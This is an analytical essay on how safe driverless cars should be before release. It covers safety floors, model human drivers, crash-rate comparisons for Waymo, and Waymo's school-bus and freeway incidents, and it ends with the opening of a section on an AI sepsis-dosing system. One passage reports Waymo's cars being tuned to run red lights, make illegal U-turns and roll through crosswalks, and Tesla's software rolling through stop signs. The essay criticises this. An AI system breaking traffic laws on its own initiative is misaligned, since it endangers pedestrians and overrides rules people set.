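The result therefore depends heavily on how fast people adopt the cars. If early release made the public so wary that the share started at 1% and grew by only 1 point a year, it would save 750 lives in ten years. That is still more than waiting would save over the same period, but waiting would have saved more in total by year 12. The insurer Direct Line, which wanted a higher standard, told the Law Commissions that more accidents could cause long-term problems with take-up.

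In the third and fourth rows, cars that are 20% more dangerous than human drivers cause 40 extra deaths over the first two years, but releasing them at once saves 800 more lives overall than waiting. If total lives saved were the only test, cars that everyone knows to be worse than human drivers should be released. Nobody in the Law Commissions' review would have accepted that. Even supporters of early release want a minimum safety standard that applies however many lives early release would save. The early deaths are also more certain than the later savings, because in year 1 the improvement is only a forecast. If the cars were banned before they improved, the country would have had the deaths and none of the benefit.

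### Is the public asking for too much?

Some people want a far higher floor than any of these. Driverless Futures?, a group that responded to the Law Commissions, cited early research in which a sizeable share of the public wanted driverless cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones, a level of safety closer to that of trains and planes.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for both a low starting point and a high eventual standard. He told the Law Commissions that 5 to 10% safer than people was a reasonable start, with another 5% every other year. In November 2026, a week after California barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from its freeways, he still considered human drivers a reasonable starting point. But he said of companies that want to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer", as Sataua (2026),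 in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reports. Even one order of magnitude means 90% fewer crashes, which his earlier schedule would take 34 years to reach. (Waymo says its cars are already past that for crashes causing serious injury, with 95% fewer.)

Some of the reasons for demanding a much higher floor are better than others, and they can't all be dismissed as bias, even though a death is equally bad whoever or whatever was driving. The Law Commissions note that people tolerate familiar, voluntary risks more readily than new ones that others impose on them.

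One good reason to require driverless cars to be safer than human drivers by some margin is that they share their faults. A tired driver endangers the people nearby, whereas a bad software update can affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Suppose a fleet normally has 10% fewer crashes than human drivers, and an update doubles its crash rate for two months. Over the year, the fleet would have 5% more crashes than human drivers. A fleet that normally has 80% fewer crashes would still have 77% fewer after the same mistake. The margin should be larger the less a regulator knows about how the software might fail.

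The complaint that driverless cars impose a risk pedestrians never agreed to is only partly right. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and they gain if driverless cars are less likely to hit them than the drivers those cars replace. But total casualties could fall while the risk to some groups rises. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries, compared with 575 people in cars. A driverless car that protected its passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk might reduce the total and still be unfair. The remedy is a separate safety floor for each group, which does not require cars to be a hundred times safer. Britain's draft comes close to this by ruling out any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group.

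Drivers also compare the car with themselves. A car as safe as the average driver would be less safe than a sober, attentive one, so such a driver can sensibly refuse to ride in it. But nearly everyone believes they are better than average, so many people who reason this way are misjudging their own driving. After seeing the casualty figures, one workshop participant remarked that people drive differently "but all believe they are competent". A safety floor based on how well people think they drive would be too high.

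British courts imprison people who kill by dangerous driving, and the Law Commissions observe that nobody can punish a driverless car in the same way. Under a low safety standard, society would accept occasional crashes like those drunk drivers cause as part of the system. This is a fair objection to option C, though it is more about what society is willing to excuse than about how many people die.

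Novelty seems the weakest reason to hold driverless cars to a permanently higher standard. Some workshop participants said they expected to demand much more proof before the cars arrived than after they had grown used to them, as they had with planes. It is reasonable to want stronger evidence about an unfamiliar machine, but that is different from wanting the machine to be safer.

Together these reasons support a floor well above the average driver, with a margin for shared faults and protection for each group of road users. They do not justify keeping driverless cars off the road until they are a hundred times safer, because waiting can also do harm. They also give some support to Reimer's idea that the floor should rise as companies expand, since a shared fault does more damage in a larger fleet. The Law Commissions suggested something similar, a required improvement every five years for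 two decades. Britain's draft has no schedule for raising the floor, although people in the government's workshops expected the benchmark to change over time.

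## Testing a driverless car against human drivers

Two kinds of test can show whether a driverless car meets a human standard. Engineers can replay dangerous situations in a simulator, once with the car's software driving and once with a model of a human driver, and compare how often each crashes. They can do this before the car is released, and the model can represent the "careful and competent" driver of British and UN rules, but the result depends on how accurate the model is. Once the cars are on public roads, researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. This uses data from real traffic, but so far researchers have compared the cars only with average drivers.

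### A model driver with a fixed reaction time

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and do all the driving until they ask a human to take over. They must perform at least as well in danger as a competent and careful driver, so someone has to decide which crashes such a driver could prevent. The regulation's text, from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, offers a simple model driver as guidance. When another car cuts in from the next lane, the model driver behaves as follows:

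1. It ignores the other car until that car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, because cars normally wander that far.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if it would otherwise hit the other car within 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 metres per second squared. It never steers.

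Suppose the model driver is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) pulls in ahead and holds its speed. The gap closes at 10 metres per second until the model driver starts to brake.

| Stage | Time | Closing speed | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging and reacting | 1.15 s | 10 m/s | 11.50 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 10 falling to 7.72 m/s | 5.54 m |
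| Full braking | 1.02 s | 7.72 m/s falling to 0 | 3.93 m |
| Total | 2.77 s | | 20.97 m |

(The last distance is the usual $v^2/2a$, here $7.72^2 / (2 \times 7.59)$.) If the gap is more than 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone, the crash counts as preventable and an automated system must avoid it. Below 21 metres, it counts as unpreventable. A system that needed only half a second to react could avoid the crash with a gap of 14.5 metres, so it could crash at 18 metres through its own fault and still do no worse than the model. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some of the "unpreventable" crashes, but they aren't required to.

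Japanese experts built the model from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). One would therefore expect it to perform better than ordinary motorists. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested this in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, using 38 near-crashes from an American project that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the volunteer's braking with the model's.

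Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The model still crashed in three of them. It braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer had. All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways fast. The model waits 1.15 seconds before braking, however sharply the other car swerves. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars 1.9 metres, a car drifting over at half a metre per second takes about 2.5 seconds to get from the edge of its wandering zone into the way, but a car moving at 2 metres per second gets there in 0.6 seconds, before the model starts braking.

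A sample of near-crashes overstates how well the volunteers drove, since it leaves out anyone who failed to stop. That matters little here, because only three of the 685 events on the original list were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was average at best, so a careful and competent driver should have done better.

The regulation offers an alternative model, which European Commission researchers describe in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. It grades the threat from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion. In the same 38 events it never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 of them, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A standard based on it could require a system to avoid crashes that no careful person would have seen coming. So manufacturers can choose between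 a model that is probably too lenient and this one, which is probably too strict. Both models leave out steering. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) also questions whether the regulation's simplified test situations represent real traffic well enough.

### NIEON, the driver who is always attentive

Waymo built NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which reacts faster when danger is more sudden. The modeled driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* says that no such driver exists in the human population.

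NIEON's response time is based on surprise. Experiments usually time people from a clear signal, such as a sound or a brake light, but danger on the road may develop gradually, with no obvious moment to start timing. The model starts from an expectation, for example that the car ahead will keep moving, and timing begins when events stop fitting it. The response time then depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. It is short if the car ahead brakes hard, and longer if a car edges out of a side road, because that car might still stop. A fixed reaction time tends to be too slow for sudden dangers and too fast for gradual ones. Waymo based NIEON's timing on recordings of everyday driving.

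In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) put NIEON and Waymo's software into simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, over ten years. In every case another road user had created the danger. Waymo's software prevented a crash in 12 of the 16 conflicts (75%), and NIEON prevented one in 10 (62.5%). NIEON made five of its remaining six crashes less severe. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%.

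A lead of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence. The software also left a lower injury risk than NIEON in all 16 conflicts, which is stronger evidence, although these risks are estimates from a simulation that Waymo designed. The test compares only the last few moments. NIEON takes over once the conflict has begun, at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, so it benefits from any caution the software had already shown. In Waymo's earlier simulations, the software avoided more than half of the avoidable crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, and this test does not measure that ability. However, it also cannot show how often Waymo's cars create a danger themselves.

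Waymo also uses NIEON as a floor. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how the company bases the pass mark for its simulated crash tests on NIEON's performance.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. The Reference Driver also chooses what to do, watches how it turns out and changes its mind. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain the steps:

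1. The model sees other vehicles roughly as people do, by how large they look and how fast they are growing. It cannot detect growth below a certain rate, so it may miss gentle braking far ahead.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours lawful ones until the other driver breaks a rule.
3. It compares these futures with what it wants, which is mainly to keep its speed and lane, avoid harsh manoeuvres, leave a safe margin and not crash. The worse the mismatch, the faster surprise accumulates.
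4. When the accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds. Otherwise it carries on with the old plan.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked while the simulated driver was following 1.5 seconds behind at 54 km/h. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The total of 1.4 seconds resulted from the situation, whereas the 1.15 seconds in Regulation 157 is an assumption.

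The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict and then tested it, unchanged, on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. It also crashed in the same situations as people did. When an oncoming car veered straight at them, most participants failed to get out of the way, and the model failed in 82% of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many plans, its failure rate fell to 52%.

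Waymo calls the Reference Driver a benchmark for careful and competent driving, but Schumann and colleagues fitted it to ordinary participants, including their failures. It leaves out distraction, so it probably resembles an ordinary driver who is paying attention. A regulator has to decide whether that is good enough to count as careful and competent, because a close fit to the data cannot settle the question.

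Waymo says the model can also anticipate, slowing down before a conflict starts. The design allows for this because it favors actions that leave enough room to stop and actions that provide more information, for instance where something blocks the model's view. But all three conflicts in the study begin with another driver's sudden mistake, so they barely test anticipation. Each also involves only one other vehicle, which never reacts. Waymo's announcement gives no results for its own cars against the Reference Driver. Waymo does offer the research code free for non-commercial use, so outsiders can run the comparison on conflicts that Waymo didn't choose.

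### Counting crashes: the IIHS study

Replays cannot measure how often dangerous situations arise. Researchers need data on crashes and miles driven for that. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared crashes over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles with crashes over 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

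The two groups are hard to compare because they report different things. People often tell nobody about a dented bumper, while federal rules at the time made companies report even trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records covering every company with driverless cars, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 of these because the incident had not happened on a public road (88), was not really a crash (76, including one where a parking barrier came down on the car), or happened while the automation was not driving (107). Some incidents were excluded for more than one reason. Removing two more with unusable descriptions left 736.

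The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the doors. They answered yes if an airbag went off, and no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They kept the 80 crashes they marked yes and the 79 they marked maybe. Waymo accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 nobody was in the driver's seat.

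The rates per million miles follow directly. The human figure is 901,525 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 221,992 million miles.

$$\frac{64}{49.957} = 1.28 \qquad \frac{901{,}525}{221{,}992} = 4.06 \qquad 1 - \frac{1.28}{4.06} = 0.68$$

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 75%.

The comparison could be wrong if the researchers misjudged which incidents people would report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes instead of 64. The researchers excluded 308 other driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, so the advantage would disappear only if 139 of those, or nearly half, should have been counted. Across all companies, 16% of the excluded incidents mentioned the police in some way, which gives some indication of how many were wrongly excluded. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the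 count, its total would rise to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

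Austin's figure is almost meaningless because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two there, where human drivers would have had 1.9, and with one fewer its rate would have been 48% lower than theirs. The difference in where the miles were driven is a more serious concern, since Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco and people did only an eighth of theirs there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city corrects for this, and it changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

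Small counts also limit what the study can show about particular types of road user. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the data are consistent with anything from 62% below the human rate to well over three times that rate. This result would not help a regulator who wanted a separate safety floor for cyclists.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own running comparison, which covers more than five times the distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in the same four areas and Atlanta with no human driver.

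| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The longer distance settles some of what the IIHS study could not. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, where its benchmark implies 65.

The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's own count of its miles and the crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the same rates for them.

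### Where the crash comparison is weak

People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To account for this, Teoh and colleagues discarded Waymo's minor incidents. Waymo instead assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the human injury rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The 32% figure is a national average, and local reporting may differ.

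The choice of roads affects the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo used the city and gave most weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a taxi downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is about 64% below the corrected IIHS rate, compared with the 90% the company reports against its own benchmark.

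Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because nobody has data on human mileage by hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. Differences in speed may bias it in Waymo's favor, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers', were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less. Both analyses exclude freeways, so they offer no evidence on how safe Waymo's cars are there.

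Empty cars also lower the injury count. Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

All these human rates describe the average driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people too, but no one records how many miles such people drive. A 68% reduction would meet a "careful and competent" standard only if careful drivers crash at least 32% as often as the average driver, and no one knows whether they do.

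Waymo keeps changing its software, but its figures pool every version since the service began, so a bad update could go unnoticed among 271 million miles of good results. Suppose an update doubled the rate of crashes with serious injuries. Over the next 10 million miles, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which probably nobody would notice. An increase in injury crashes of all kinds would be noticeable sooner, since their expected number would rise from about 7 to 13 if their rate also doubled. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it would see this increase within weeks, but only after the extra injuries had happened.

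### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than people. Americans at the time were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has that rate, $r$, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-rn}$. The chance falls to 5% when

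$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, testers can be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving if the improvement is modest. RAND estimates about 11 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer. Wang and colleagues cite a German estimate that it would take 6.62 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles) to show that a car is about twice as safe.

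Waymo has now almost reached the 275 million miles, but the national death rate is the wrong comparison for taxis on city streets. The IIHS data provide a better one. They show 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one in three chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars during the study is therefore very weak evidence of how they compare with human drivers.

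Average human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one or none, that would be fairly good evidence that they are less deadly than the average driver, but two would not settle the question. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human benchmark rate, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained the police report.

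Three against 58 is a strong result. Even if Waymo was lucky and the long-run number for that distance is nearer nine, the reduction would be about 85%. Only a very poor benchmark or many missing reports could account for all of that reduction. Today's mileage is enough to show that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average drivers on city streets. It is not yet enough to estimate the death rate reliably, and it may never be for any single version of the software, because Waymo will have replaced that version long before it has driven billions of miles. For a new release, regulators will have to rely on replays that compare it with a model driver, and on injury crashes as an early warning.

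## Driving behaviour that crash rates do not capture

On city streets, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers do. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways, and the federal regulator NHTSA opened a new inquiry into how they behave around school buses. In both cases the cars had broken a rule that protects people on foot, then broken it again after Waymo changed the software. Neither action followed a reported injury.

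### From timid to assertive

For years people complained that Waymo's cars were too timid. The cars sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitated to merge, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro*. Such a car rarely hits anything, but it delays the traffic behind it, which a crash rate does not measure.

In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively. That June the local news site SFist described them starting to move forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, which most human drivers do although it is technically illegal. *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report of illegal U-turns, aggressive lane changes and cars running red lights. Police in San Bruno stopped one car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a fine because it had no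 driver. A law that took effect in July 2026 makes the operating company liable.

Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. He added that road rules can conflict, as when a delivery truck blocks a lane and a driver must either cross the double yellow line or obstruct traffic. People, he said, know to go round carefully. His colleague David Margines argued that assertive cars are also safer because they do what other people on the road expect. He said Waymo's data supported this, but SFist had not seen it.

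These are good reasons for passing the truck and for merging more firmly. They don't justify running a red light, where no rules conflict. The argument from predictability also depends on who is predicting. The driver behind may expect a rolling start at a crosswalk, but a blind pedestrian who is still crossing needs the car to stay still.

Many designers aim for human-like driving because they expect people to accept it more readily. Passengers can notice when it is missing. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), 69 people rode around Guangzhou behind a curtain and recognised the AI driver more often than expected by chance. But the study did not test whether driving like a person is always desirable, and a recall by Tesla shows that it can be a fault.

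Early in 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their experimental self-driving software could roll through all-way stops. Tesla had designed the cars to do this at up to 5.6 miles per hour when they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, much as many people do. Tesla knew of no crashes that resulted, but it disabled the feature after meeting with NHTSA. The design had turned a risk that a driver takes on a single occasion into a policy for thousands of cars. A system trained to imitate recordings of human drivers could pick up the same habit without any engineer having chosen it.

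### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and on most roads traffic in both directions must wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It had a media report of only one incident, but thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. One human driver's mistake would not support a similar inference about other drivers, because they don't share software as Waymo's cars do.

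In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two features that worked badly together:

1. The cars were already designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus. The car then drove on to clear the way, while the stop arm was still out.

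Waymo does not link this to the assertive style, but both were meant to avoid holding others up. Engineers finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had by then documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped, then moved off while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Writing on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) pressed the company for an answer in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused to stop operating at those times because it believed the update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

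Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after the software update was complete, and the regulator's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was inadequate. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

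At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the software alone would have missed this error, so any test of how the cars respond to school buses has to include the remote assistants.

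Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Drivers in the United States do this about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate in Education Week (2026). *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

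He may be right. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 42 million illegal passes is roughly 13 per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have illegally passed about 25 school buses a week in late 2025, while Austin's district counted about two dozen cases in the first five months of the school year. But Austin is only one city, and NHTSA keeps the total for the fleet confidential. The comparison is also with the average driver, whereas a careful and competent driver does not pass a stopped school bus.

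### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

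Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars for an update meant to help them recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also gave its remote staff more ways to help and improved its information about planned closures. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Sataua reports that passenger rides came back gradually from late July.

On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all lanes, usually to clear a hazard ahead. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

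On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active work zones, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has set no end date for the ban, which will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

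### Why a good average does not settle these cases

Waymo's crash figures exclude freeways, so Waymo could not have used them to address the DMV's concern. A crash rate averaged over all driving is also hardly affected by violations of rules for rare situations, such as stopped school buses, traffic breaks and road closures. Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses per million miles, illegally passes every one, and injures a child once in 100,000 passes. That would add 0.001 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, and the fleet would still be 82% below the human benchmark.

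A fault shared by every car in a fleet also concentrates the danger. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet have the same average error rate, each wrongly entering one in every 100 closed lanes they come to. The human errors are scattered, so any one road crew sees a stray car now and then. The fleet's cars may all handle 99 closures correctly and all enter the hundredth, where the crew faces one car after another.

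But a shared fault is also easier to stop. After the first car goes wrong, the company can keep the rest of its fleet away, which nobody can do with human drivers. Regulators should therefore measure how quickly a company stops an error from recurring, as well as how often errors happen. California already regulates response times in emergencies. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

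People on foot also act on what they expect a car to do. A child may step into the road because the car has stopped, and a road worker may turn away from traffic because cones close the lane. A car that stops for a bus and then moves off can be more dangerous than one that never slows, because a child can see that the other car is still coming. Crash counts include such mistakes only when the car hits someone.

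### The argument from total harm

Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt can reply that these cases are a distraction, because if Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall, any restriction that sends riders back to human drivers will lead to more injuries. Even Reimer, who wants a much higher standard as companies expand, told Sataua that people shouldn't expect the technology to work perfectly.

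Austin's request that Waymo suspend driving at school times is a good test of this argument. Suppose the suspension would have shifted 100,000 miles of travel a week to human drivers and prevented two illegal passes a week. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.20 more serious-injury crashes per million miles than its cars, so the suspension would cause 0.02 more of these crashes a week. It would reduce serious injuries overall only if more than one illegal pass in 100 seriously hurt someone. At that rate, the 42 million illegal passes a year would seriously hurt 420,000 people, far more than are actually hurt.

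On these assumptions Waymo was right to keep operating, even though it was too confident in its update. This conclusion depends on how riders would have travelled instead. If only 1,000 miles a week had shifted to human drivers, the threshold would have been one pass in 10,000, and it would have been much less clear whether Waymo was right.

Nobody can do the same calculation for the freeway ban without a freeway crash rate for Waymo. Some riders will switch to human drivers, and others will take a Waymo along city streets, which generally have more crashes per mile, so the ban may well cause some injuries. But Waymo had already tried a narrower remedy, with new software and better information about planned closures, and its cars still drove into a work zone. This makes the DMV's decision easier to defend than a ban after the first incident would have been.

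The argument from total harm is therefore strong against broad restrictions, especially where the cars have a good record. But it gives no reason to tolerate cars failing to stay stopped for school buses, because staying stopped delays a car by a few seconds and does not make it worse at avoiding other crashes.

### Which behaviours need their own pass mark

A behaviour needs a separate pass mark if people rely on it for their safety and a fault in it would take a long time to show up in crash counts. Otherwise, a developer can reasonably accept worse performance on it in exchange for fewer crashes or smoother traffic.

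| Behaviour | Separate pass mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staying stopped for a school bus | Yes | Children cross because traffic has stopped |
| Keeping out of closed lanes | Yes | Crews work on foot beside fast traffic |
| Obeying police and emergency crews | Yes | They may be responding to a danger the car cannot detect |
| Stopping fully at stop signs | Yes, unless lawmakers relax the rule for everyone | Pedestrians rely on it, and a company should not choose which laws apply to its cars |
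| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | No, if the way is clear | Waiting also breaks a rule, and it blocks the road |
| Merging firmly or passing close to obstacles | No | Poor judgement would soon show up as minor collisions |

The pass mark should count failures per encounter, because a rate per mile hides them. It should also be based on careful drivers, because a standard based on all drivers would excuse illegal passes, which number 42 million a year. Such a test is feasible. By the formula RAND used for deaths, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. A company could collect these from its driving logs and on closed tracks, with actors or dummies in place of children, and repeat the track tests for each major software release.

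Cars that fail should not automatically lose access to every road. The regulator could first require a correction and restrict them only where the fault matters, such as near stopped buses or on freeways with planned closures. If the fault returns after the company says it is fixed, the regulator has good reason to widen the restriction until the company provides evidence from new encounters that the fix works.

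## Judging treatment advice that departs from doctors' practice

Hospitals cannot experiment freely with a program that recommends drug doses, because a bad policy could kill patients before anyone noticed. Researchers therefore judge such programs mainly from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. This method is least reliable where the program's recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions, which is also where the program might improve on them.

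The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure may fall so low that the organs get too little oxygen. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury. They first give fluids through a vein and, if these are not enough, add vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors still debate the right balance.

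### How the AI Clinician chose its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance. They built their system, the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital, keeping a fifth of them aside for checking:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
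2. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination.
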